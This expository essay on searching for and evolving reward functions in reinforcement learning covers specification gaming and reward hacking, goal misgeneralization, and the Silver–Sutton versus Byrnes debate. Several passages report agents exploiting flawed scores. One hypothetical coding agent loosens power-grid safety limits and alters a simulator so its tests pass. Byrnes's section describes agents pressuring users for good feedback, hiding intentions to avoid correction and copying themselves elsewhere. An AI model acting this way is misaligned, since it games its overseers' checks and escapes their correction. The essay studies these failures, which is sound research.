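Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent could see and how much energy it had, and produced a number rating the situation. The agent inherited this network, which stayed fixed for life. The action network, which chose the agent's moves, started with inherited weights that the agent changed by learning. At each step, the agent's reward came from comparing its current evaluation with the previous one.

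An agent could reproduce once it had stored enough energy, either by copying its genes with mutations or by mixing them with a neighbor's. It died if it ran out of energy or met a predator. No outside fitness function ranked the agents, so the evaluations that spread were those that helped agents live long enough to reproduce.

Trees protected agents from predators, and the agents evolved to like being near them. Agents also got better at acting on their evaluations throughout their lives. Christian recounts that by old age, some were so good at staying near trees that they never left to find food and starved, which Ackley called "tree senility". They were past reproductive age, so dying did not reduce their number of offspring, and selection did nothing to prevent it. The end of reproduction had the same effect here as the end of the test in the star-map example, where a test of 20,000 steps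 misses an agent that stops eating after 40,000.

Ackley and Littman's agents were rewarded for changes in their evaluation of their situation, as in potential-based shaping, but this did not prevent them from pursuing a useful step for its own sake. Shaping is safe because the agent also has a reward for the real objective, which determines the best policy once the shaping terms cancel. Ackley and Littman's agents had no other reward. The changes in evaluation over a lifetime add up to the last evaluation minus the first, so such an agent does best to reach the situation it rates highest and stay there. If it rates being near a tree highest, any step away lowers its evaluation, and it learns not to take that step.

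Christian also reports that agents that simply liked food sometimes ate everything around them and starved later. The most successful agents had evaluations that rated food as good only when they approached it from the north or south, which apparently kept them from eating too fast. This would have stopped working for a more capable agent, which could have walked around each plant and approached it from the north.

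The original study gives a weak basis for exact claims. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it included no statistical tests and left many settings unstated. They rebuilt the world and published their code. In their version, an agent in a tree is invisible to predators but cannot move until it climbs down. They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, up to a limit of 2,000 steps, and recorded how long each population lasted:

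| Neural-network agents | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Mitchell and Forrest report the same order for the original experiment, in which learning and evolution together did slightly better than learning alone, and evolution alone did much worse. The new figures support that general result, but they don't test the story about the trees, because a population's survival doesn't show how individual agents died.

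Mitchell and Forrest describe another change in the original populations that affects how far an evolved reward could be trusted. In early generations, the genes that made agents rate food as good varied little, because agents needed that evaluation to learn to approach food. Later, agents inherited the habit of approaching food directly. The genes for this habit became more uniform, while the genes for the evaluation began to vary. Once agents were born with the right behavior, a poor evaluation harmed them less, so selection no longer kept it accurate. Such an agent would behave well at first, but the longer it lived, the more its behavior would depend on that evaluation.

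## Does a searched reward still work when the environment changes?

On the star map with three-step arms, a perfect learner that can wait keeps eating despite a center bonus of 0.05. With ten-step arms, the limit is 0.025, so the same bonus would make it wait at the center and never eat. A search that ran only on the smaller map could score bonuses of 0.02 and 0.05 equally, and the difference would appear only on the larger map.

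Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a searched reward using the same ordinary learning algorithm throughout. Metoyer first moved the reward to a new task, then changed what one action did.

### A reward made of four needs

The experiment used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward gives the agent four needs: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close a door or box. A need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 in every episode (one attempt at the task). Three numbers describe each need:

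- The weight w, between −1 and 1, sets how much the need counts.
- The relief, between 0 and 1, is the amount by which the matching event lowers the need.
- The refill rate is the amount by which the need grows at each step, and it can be zero.

The agent's total drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

and its reward for a step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. The agent receives this in addition to the task's own reward, which is close to 1 for a quick solution and 0 for a failure.

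In the best reward from the evolutionary search, the door need has a weight of 0.406 and a relief of 0.690. Opening the first door lowers this need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.406 × 0.5², or about 0.10. The need never refills, so later doors give no reward. The first pickup gives 0.16 and the first drop gives 0.24. Rewarding the drop most can make sense because a MiniGrid agent carries only one object at a time, so in some tasks it has to put the key down before it can pick up the target.

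The reward at each step is the reduction in drive, so the total over an episode equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Here that total can never exceed the starting drive of 0.64, whereas an agent could collect an ordinary center bonus forever.

### Moving the reward to a new task

Metoyer searched for the twelve numbers with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, and with random search. In each generation, CMA-ES drew ten candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifted and reshaped the distribution towards those that scored best. It ran for 12 generations, or 120 candidates. The random search drew another 120 candidates without using earlier scores to guide later draws.

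Agents trained with each candidate on two tasks, with three runs of about 2 million steps per task. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. UnlockPickup also involves a key and a locked door. A candidate's score was the agents' average success rate over the whole of training, so it depended on how early they learned as well as whether they learned.

Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each method ten more times per task. The CMA-ES finalists had all scored higher than the random-search finalists, but retraining reversed the order. The CMA-ES scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18, while the random-search scores rose by 0.02 to 0.11. Picking the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck, which may explain the losses but not the gains. Metoyer kept the best finalist from each method. The two searches and the retraining took 1,560 training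 runs.

The new task, KeyCorridor, has several closed doors. The agent has to fetch the key from a closed side room, then unlock another door to reach the target. For comparison, Metoyer trained agents with the task's reward alone, with an added bonus for views rarely seen in the episode, and with a hand-designed reward for three needs from Metoyer's earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026). The table gives the average success rate during training and, in brackets, how many of 20 runs solved the task reliably by the end.

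| Reward | DoorKey (in the search) | UnlockPickup (in the search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Task only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Task and novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

On the new task, the CMA-ES reward did significantly better than the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and the task's reward alone. Metoyer had published the plan for these tests before the search began, so the comparison could not have been chosen afterwards. On the two tasks used in the search, the rewards from CMA-ES and random search did not differ significantly.

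The hand-designed reward did much better still on KeyCorridor, but Metoyer had adapted it to that task so that its pickup need responds only to keys and its door need only to opening the door that was locked at the start. Its third need, for new views, is the same on every task. On UnlockPickup, where it rewards any pickup and any door opening, it did far worse than the CMA-ES reward. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the CMA-ES reward does less well on KeyCorridor because its door need gives a reward only once, and the first door the agent opens there is often not the locked one. If so, the search had fitted the reward to a regularity of its two training tasks, where rewarding the first door opened was enough.

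The experiment shows that a searched reward can help on a task outside the search. It gives little evidence of how often this happens, since it tested only one new task, which also involved a key and a locked door. It compares two individual rewards, so it can't show which search method is better in general.

### An action that satisfies every need

MiniGrid agents have seven actions, and one of them, "done", has no effect in these tasks. Metoyer changed "done" to set all four needs to zero, and trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward. The layout, the learning algorithm and the number of actions stayed the same. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. Agents with only the task's own reward had averaged 0.286, so agents now apparently did worse with the searched reward than without it, although that comparison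 uses different random seeds.

An agent can earn more of this reward by solving the task than by giving up on it. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.64 in an episode. In 200 DoorKey layouts that Metoyer checked for the earlier paper, the shortest solution took between 9 and 26 steps, and a solution that short earns at least 0.96 from the task alone. An agent could press "done" once and then go to the goal, for a total of about 1.6. A stronger learner might therefore do well in this world, whereas on the star map it is more likely to stay at the center.

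Late in training, the agents took the action on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice, so they were not taking it compulsively either. Their choices stayed far more random than those of agents without the reset, which suggests that the agents with the reset had not learned the task.

The formula suggests why. Three of the four needs never refill, so after one press of "done", the key and the door give no reward for the rest of the episode. A new agent acts at random and presses "done" about once every seven steps, usually before it reaches the key. The reward then no longer encourages the steps that lead to the goal. This explains why the reward stops helping, but not why the result is worse than with the task's own reward.

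The hand-designed reward had failed in the same way, so searching for a reward did not cause the problem, though it did not prevent it either. In Metoyer's earlier experiments on DoorKey, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without a reset but in only 2 of 80 with one, even though the best plan still led to the goal in every layout checked. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20, so the problem was easy to fix once someone knew about the reset.

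Metoyer did not repeat the search with the reset available, so we do not know whether the search would have found a reward that discourages using it. Some candidates would discourage it, because a press at the start of an episode gives a reward of a quarter of the sum of the four weights, and for those candidates the sum is negative. But candidates with a positive weight for doors scored 0.351 on average and those with a negative weight only 0.075, so a reward that discouraged the reset might also have been less helpful.

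### Why more searching does not help

If two reward functions give the same number in every situation that agents encounter during a search, agents learn the same way under both, produce the same histories and receive the same fitness. The search then gives no basis for choosing between them, no matter how many candidates it tries or how long the agents live. For example, in a world with one locked door, a reward for opening any door is indistinguishable from a reward for opening the locked door. Similarly, if finding the key is the only way to lower a need, a reward for lowering the need by finding the key is indistinguishable from a reward for lowering it by any means.

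A feature that was always useful during the search scores the same as one that is useful for a reason that will persist. For example, if someone opened a direct passage between two arms of the star, the bonus would still favor the center even though the agent could bypass it when moving between those arms.

Adding the changed environment to the search may not be enough, because the search ranks rewards by their average. Metoyer's figures give an idea of the size of this problem. In ordinary DoorKey levels, the CMA-ES reward raises average success by about 0.54 over the task's own reward, and in levels with the reset it lowers it by 0.15. In a mixture of the two, it would still have the higher average unless the reset was present in more than about 78% of levels:

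0.54 / (0.54 + 0.15) ≈ 0.78

A search would reject this reward sooner if another candidate helped as much in ordinary levels and did better with the reset. Including the problem in the search therefore helps only if the candidates include a better reward. The designer also has to think of the problem, or find it through a test that can reveal such faults in advance.

### How the food supply shapes the reward

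Chance also shapes the parts of a reward that hardly affect fitness. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated a population of round agents that move around a walled area and eat. Agents gain energy by eating and use it up by moving and staying alive. Those with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and there is no separate fitness function.

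Each agent inherits two reward weights from its parent, with small random changes. One multiplies the amount of food eaten and the other the force of the agent's movements. The agent starts life with a random policy and learns from the resulting reward using PPO. The weights began close to zero and evolved for 300 to 400 generations.

Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive reward for food and a negative one for movement, since movement wastes energy. The food reward became strongly positive in all five runs. The movement reward became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two, even though movement accounted for roughly half to two thirds of the energy that agents used. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which have not yet found any food, but becomes a disadvantage once they know how to forage.

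They then let new populations evolve in worlds with a different food supply:

| World | Food eaten per step | Average lifetime (steps) | Evolved reward for food | Evolved reward for movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0010 | 6,310 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Larger area, same food | 0.0008 | 5,718 | Positive | Either, slightly lower than baseline |
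| Smaller area, same food | 0.0045 | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food clustered in the center | 0.0039 | 74,318 | Little change | Little change |
| Food cluster that moves | 0.00096 | 6,794 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative |

Where food was easy to get, agents survived regardless of their rewards, so selection hardly changed the reward weights. The moving cluster of food was about as hard to live on as the baseline food supply, but agents there evolved a different reward for movement. The evolved reward therefore depended on where the food was as well as how much there was.

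In another world, some of the food was poisonous and drained the agents' energy. The agents could tell it apart from normal food, yet in most runs they evolved a positive reward for eating it. They survived because their reward for normal food was higher. If normal food became scarce, they might die from eating the poisonous food.

This last step is a prediction, because Kanagawa and Doya evolved a separate population in each world and never moved agents between worlds. Their results show that the environment determines which reward evolves, but not how badly that reward would perform in a different environment.

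### Rewards that keep changing

If no fixed reward suits every environment, the reward could change with the environment. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested a method called RULE on simulated creatures that eat plants, reproduce and pick up objects. Their reward had terms for eating, offspring, pain and four kinds of goods, including coins. Coins were useless, but each one initially brought a reward of 0.3, compared with 1 for an offspring.

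Under RULE, the size of each reward stays fixed during a creature's life and changes when it gives birth. The mother has inherited an expectation of how much reward she should have collected from each source by her age. If she has collected more than expected from coins, her offspring inherit a slightly larger reward for coins and a higher expectation, and if she has collected less, they inherit a slightly smaller reward and a lower expectation. Only the penalty for pain never changes.

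By itself, this rule would make successful coin collectors produce offspring that are even keener on coins. Selection corrects this, because creatures that spend their time collecting coins eat less and have fewer offspring to inherit their taste.

Bailey gradually increased the coin supply from 10 every ten seconds to more than 100. With fixed rewards, all the populations died out. Letting the creatures keep learning only delayed extinction, because they were still learning to collect coins. With RULE, 83% of populations survived a fast increase and 80% survived a slower one. In the survivors, the reward for a coin had fallen to about 0.03 or 0.04, and they left many coins on the ground.

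The method could also strengthen a reward that had played no role before. Bailey trained creatures without coins and set the coin reward close to zero. The reward stayed near zero when useless coins appeared, but rose to its maximum of 1 when the new objects were "vitamins" that increased energy and fertility.

RULE failed when conditions worsened too quickly. All 12 populations died out when the supply of a strong poison rose fast. When the creatures' bodies were also evolving, all 12 died out under a fast increase in ordinary coins, but 75% survived a slower increase. The method learns from creatures that do badly, so it can make a correction only after some have been harmed.

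RULE can also adjust only terms that the reward already contains, as Bailey points out. In Metoyer's experiment, it could have reduced the weights of the four needs, but it could not have penalized pressing "done" unless someone had included a term for that. RULE favors whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, so a designer who wanted something else would have to make survival depend on it.

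### When the reward is right but the agent learns something else

An agent can also fail in a new environment even when its reward matches the designer's objective exactly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In its best-known example, the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

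Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why the success rate alone can mislead. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%), and the difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava rather than from looking for the coin.

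The CoinRun agent had trained only in the old levels. More training with the coin in other places would correct its failure, because it is still rewarded only for reaching the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was also enough. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, trained from the beginning in the world with the reset, and most still failed.

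A trained agent can pursue a means to its reward as if it were an end in itself, and inspecting the reward function would not reveal this. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agents often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

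*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how common training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one have to be. In a maze where the cheese was nearly always in the corner, agents learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In a similar maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in about 1% of levels. The paper also proves that if such levels are rare enough, an agent that pursues the wrong goal in all of them can still count as almost optimal in training.

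The order of training matters too. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another. When both objects were the same color, for example, agents came to value that color more, and valued the new object's shape much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the objects could change the final preferences considerably, so two agents trained on the same rewards can end up with different goals.

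One remedy is to train the agent more often on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. This taught agents in the corner maze to find the cheese even when it was away from the corner in only 1% of the original levels. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward favors the right goal in those rare levels. A searched reward may not, because the search may never have tested it there. If it favors the wrong goal, extra training on those levels would reinforce the wrong behavior.

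## Does automatic search only move the problem to the fitness function?

In the grid experiments, the designer wanted agents to eat and the fitness function counted meals, so a higher score always meant more of what the designer wanted. Most goals can't be counted so directly. Someone who wants a robot to keep an office clean has to measure something like the amount of dirt it collects, which is itself a proxy. The search then selects the reward function that makes agents collect the most dirt.

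### The specification problem one level up

People use automatic search to find reward functions partly because the ones they write themselves are often bad. But the search ranks its candidates by a fitness function, and a person who can't express a goal as a reward may do no better expressing it as a fitness function. Searching for the fitness function as well would require another score to rank those candidates.

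Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that evolutionary computation has no procedure for specifying a correct and complete fitness function for systems that deal with people. If a cleaning robot's fitness counts each mess it cleans up, evolution may produce a robot that makes messes to clean up. When Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, he scored them by forward motion and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Researchers usually patch the fitness function after such a surprise and try again. They rarely publish the failed versions, so Lehman suspects that these failures are more common than the literature shows.

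*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior from across machine learning. In many of them, a system exploits a flaw in its score or its environment. In one, Bird and Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times per second. They let evolution connect transistors on a real circuit board, but left out capacitors, which normally set the timing. The fitness function rewarded any measurable output, a frequency near the target and a steady rhythm. Evolution produced a circuit with an almost perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough to score well over the 2 milliseconds (about 50 cycles) that the fitness function covered.

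A search for rewards differs from this in that its agents never receive the fitness score, so they don't learn to exploit it directly. A flaw in the fitness function matters only if some candidate reward happens to lead agents to exploit it. But selection then favors that reward, just as it favored the radio.

### Judging the outcome instead of each step

A fitness function may still be easier to write than a reward function, because it only has to measure success once the agent has finished. A reward function also has to give the agent enough signals along the way to learn from.

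In the video game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. As Dharna and colleagues explain, a program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's points. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. A designer who scores only wins doesn't have to decide how much killing a monster is worth, and so can't set that number too high.

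Several mistakes described earlier are also mistakes about how to reward individual steps. The experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study misjudged how rewards add up over time, and conflation is the mistake of rewarding a state for what it leads to. A fitness function that counts an agent's total meals at the end of its life avoids both mistakes.

A score that is easy to write, such as whether the agent wins, may be useless to a search. If no agent ever wins, every candidate reward scores zero and the search can't rank them. The designer then has to give partial credit for progress, which requires the same judgments about intermediate steps as writing the reward by hand.

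The score also has to cover everything that matters about the outcome. Lehman gives an example from earlier work in which a robot reaches its destination but knocks over an expensive vase on the way. A fitness function that checks only whether the robot arrived describes the goal correctly and still counts this as a success.

An objective that scores outcomes leaves the agent free to choose its methods. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls such objectives consequentialist and contrasts them with objectives that score the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people. With a consequentialist objective, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the agent might use a harmful method that the designer never thought to forbid.

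### Where the score comes from

Eureka scored its agents with existing tests of success for each task. Such tests can be wrong. Dharna and colleagues recount another NetHack experiment, in which Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on a reward derived from a language model's judgments of what looked like progress. The agents had to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. They passed the test 40% of the time, far more often than expected, but did so without leaving the first level. The test counted a success when a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The agents killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random and could look like the Oracle.

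Agents trained with earlier methods had not found this flaw. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their reward made the agent explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game. A better reward can therefore expose faults in a test that had worked well enough for weaker agents.

**Human preferences.** REvolve's evaluators compared videos instead. People can notice faults that nobody thought to include in a test, but they can judge only what they see. In a 2017 experiment, people compared clips of a robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to help people judge depth. People also get tired of comparing candidates, as Lehman notes, which limits how many comparisons a search can use.

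**Demonstrations.** Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, evolve reward programs from recordings of an expert doing the task. A language model looks at some of the expert's behavior and writes a first set of programs. In each generation, it revises some of the better programs after seeing states that they scored badly. The fitness of a reward r is

f(r) = 𝔼_expert[log D(s)] + 𝔼_other[log(1 − D(s))]

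D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. D(s) lies between 0 and 1 and serves as an estimate of the probability that state s came from the expert. Fitness is therefore high if the reward is high in the expert's states and low in the other states, which initially come from a random agent. In tests on simulated walking robots, Sapora and colleagues also trained an agent on the best reward and added its behavior to the non-expert data. If that agent had found a loophole, later rewards would score better by giving the loophole a low value.

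This fitness function takes little compute because it doesn't require a test of success or training an agent on each candidate reward. In a set of small grid worlds, eight expert recordings per task were enough to find rewards that ranked all the expert's successful states above the others. On most of these tasks, agents trained on these rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true task reward. But when the task was to open a matching door, they succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. In a task with two doors, agents got stuck when trained on a reward that was correct but gave too little guidance, until the language model revised it to rise steadily along the expert's path. A perfect score therefore didn't guarantee that agents could learn from a reward, because the fitness function doesn't measure how well they learn from it.

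Demonstrations can also leave the goal unclear. In a test with a phone's clock app, the language model could discard recorded states that it classified as unnecessary for the task, so part of the score depended on the model's interpretation of what the person was trying to do.

An accurate score may take too much computation to use on every candidate. *EvoNav* (2026), a search for robot-navigation rewards, therefore begins with a simple check that compares how each candidate reward and a fixed rule rank a set of possible paths. The rule puts reaching the goal first, then making progress, then avoiding collisions. Only the candidates that pass this check go on to more realistic tests. A reward that put avoiding collisions before making progress would do badly on the check, so the search might discard it before a realistic test could show that it was better.

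### Rubrics that change during training

Researchers who train a language model on open-ended questions often base the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria for grading each answer. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the model whose answers the rubrics grade. Models trained this way did better overall than models trained with other rubric-based methods, including on tasks unlike those in training. *EvoRubrics* suggests that fixed rubrics are more likely to overfit the training tasks.

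The rubrics and the answers both change in this arrangement, so it has no obvious counterpart to the meal count. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes rubrics that evolve with the model as self-sustaining and needing no outside supervision. The designer no longer has to specify a score for judging the rubrics, but if the generator and the model drift together towards answers that people don't want, nothing in training will correct them.

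An outside test can still reveal this drift. On RubricBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers, the trained generator in *EvoRubrics* scored higher than the untrained model. That is some evidence that its rubrics had not drifted, at least on the kinds of answers in the test.

### When raising the proxy can do no harm

A designer who must rely on a proxy wants one that is safe however hard an agent or a search optimizes it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no policy change that raises the expected proxy return can lower the expected true return.

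This is a much stronger condition than having the right best policy. On the star map with three-step arms, a center bonus of 0.05 is small enough that a perfect learner keeps eating. But consider three ways an agent might behave under it:

| Behavior | Meals per step | Reward per step, including the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips of 14 steps | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| Slow round trips of 28 steps | 0.036 | 0.039 |
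| Waiting at the center | 0 | 0.050 |

An agent that switches from slow round trips to waiting increases its reward but stops eating. The agent can therefore hack the bonus, even though the policy with the highest reward is the one the designer wants.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hardly any proxy meets their condition if the agent may follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem, an unhackable proxy must then either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in behavior will raise one sum and lower the other.

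Potential-based shaping passes this test because it changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount.

The result is less strict if the agent can follow only a finite number of policies, because useful unhackable proxies then always exist. This is of limited help in a search, which tests a finite number of agents. Even if a proxy is safe for every policy those agents followed, an agent that keeps learning afterwards can move to a policy that none of them tried.

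*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. It also argues that optimizing a proxy isn't necessarily hacking if the result falls short of the best true reward. On that view, the small center bonus is probably a reasonable proxy, since it helps a new agent learn and a perfect learner still eats.

### How much a score has to convey

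*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make a consequentialist objective safe. In its model, the designer first fixes the proxy reward. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper defines a catastrophe by comparing two extremes. An untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward, such as the output of a random neural network, might rearrange the world into something people would hate. The paper assumes the first outcome is much better by human standards, and calls an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

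To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · [ V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)) ]

V is the safety threshold. The small number v is the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The part in square brackets roughly measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in, is p. This probability matters because any given safe outcome may be impossible, so the proxy has to specify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach one.

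If V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is small compared with the data that companies use to train AI systems. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of safe outcomes. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

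The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about a similar one. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups with equal rewards, but the groups' rewards are still independent of each other. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the probability of reaching a group. The requirement shrinks if agents can usually reach some outcome in a given group, but the paper argues that it may not shrink much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

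A searched reward doesn't quite fit this model, because the search adapts it to the environment. But the same reasoning applies to the fitness function and makes the regress argument more exact. A search can add any amount of information about the environment, such as where the bottlenecks are, but information about what the designer wants has to come from the score or from whatever writes the candidate rewards. In each generation of REvolve, the evaluators' 200 comparisons conveyed at most 200 bits, not counting the boxes they ticked. GPT-4, which wrote the reward programs, had already learned far more than that about driving from human text.

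A third theorem shows that, however few bits the designer conveys, some proxy will lead to a better result than an uninformed policy if the agent optimizes it only to a limited extent. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, and it doesn't specify the limit. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a model close to its starting policy or by stopping training early. Stopping early would also have worked on the star map, because the agent ate for thousands of steps before it learned to wait at the center.

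The paper describes a coding agent for a power grid that is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down, so the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but the paper argues that nobody could list all such tricks in advance. It suggests updating the proxy reward as the agent acts, and leaves open whether that would be enough.

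### User feedback as the top-level goal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the prominent reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton propose a reward that keeps changing in response to the user. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience rather than human data. In a passage reproduced in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that going far beyond human knowledge requires "grounded" rewards, meaning signals from the environment. These can include people's reports of results, such as whether a cake was tasty.

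Suppose a user asks an agent to help them get fitter. A neural network might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. Silver and Sutton describe this as two-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it. They think a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

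This resembles the two loops of Singh, Lewis and Barto, with user feedback as the fitness function. But here the agent deals directly with the person who scores it, whereas no agent in the Hungry-Thirsty world could change how the researchers counted meals.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful agents of this kind are likely but argues that the plan would make them dangerous. He points out that an agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could increase its reward by pressuring the user into giving good reports.

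In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver responds to this sort of worry by saying that feedback would correct the agent. If an agent made so many paperclips that people became distressed, the system would register their distress and change the reward. Silver also says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes replies that choosing between rewards helps only if some of them are safe. He imagines a system that sets weights on 100 measurements, and argues that every setting would give a powerful agent a reason to do harm. He acknowledges that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread it. The searches described earlier had a similar limit, because they could select only from the rewards their candidates could express.

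Byrnes also doubts that corrections would come in time. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. He expects this to keep working until agents can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what they intend. Even a correct reward may come too late, because an agent chooses plans using its learned value function, which the reward corrects only after the agent has acted. If the agent has already copied itself to another computer, the correction no longer helps.

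Both sides accept that no single measured signal is enough. They disagree about whether feedback remains a reliable guide to what people want when the agent can influence it. The robot hand misled its judges by only seeming to grasp an object, but the researchers noticed and fixed the problem, as Silver would expect. The hand couldn't anticipate that fix, so this example doesn't test Byrnes's prediction about agents that can anticipate corrections.

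Byrnes has since called for a research field of "reward function design". He observes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He suggests, among other things, studying how the human brain's innate rewards lead to compassion, in the hope of finding a reward that would make an agent care about people. Silver and Sutton would let user feedback shape the reward as the agent learns, but Byrnes wants researchers to find a safe kind of reward before anyone builds a powerful agent with it.

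## How can a searched reward be checked before it is relied on?

Suppose a search on the star map returns a reward program that includes a bonus for the center. If the agent can wait, a perfect learner keeps eating when the bonus is 0.05 but stops when it is 0.1. The two versions may score the same on a short test, so the designer needs other checks to distinguish them.

### Reading the reward

If the reward is a short program, a person can read that it is highest at the center and work out whether waiting there would earn more than a round trip to food and water. Metoyer predicted a failure in this way. Before adding the free reset to the key-and-door task, Metoyer calculated from the searched reward's four weights that one press at the start of an episode would earn 0.64, and published the prediction that learning would collapse, which it did. The same calculation gives 0.175 for the random-search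 reward, so the agent would also earn reward for a reset in that case, though Metoyer did not test it.

Reading a reward function shows what it rewards, but not which of its terms help. In the CMA-ES reward, the largest of the four weights (0.97) is for dropping an object. In the random-search reward, that weight is slightly negative (−0.11), yet the two rewards did about equally well on the tasks used in the search. Someone who read only the CMA-ES reward might wrongly conclude that rewarding drops was essential.

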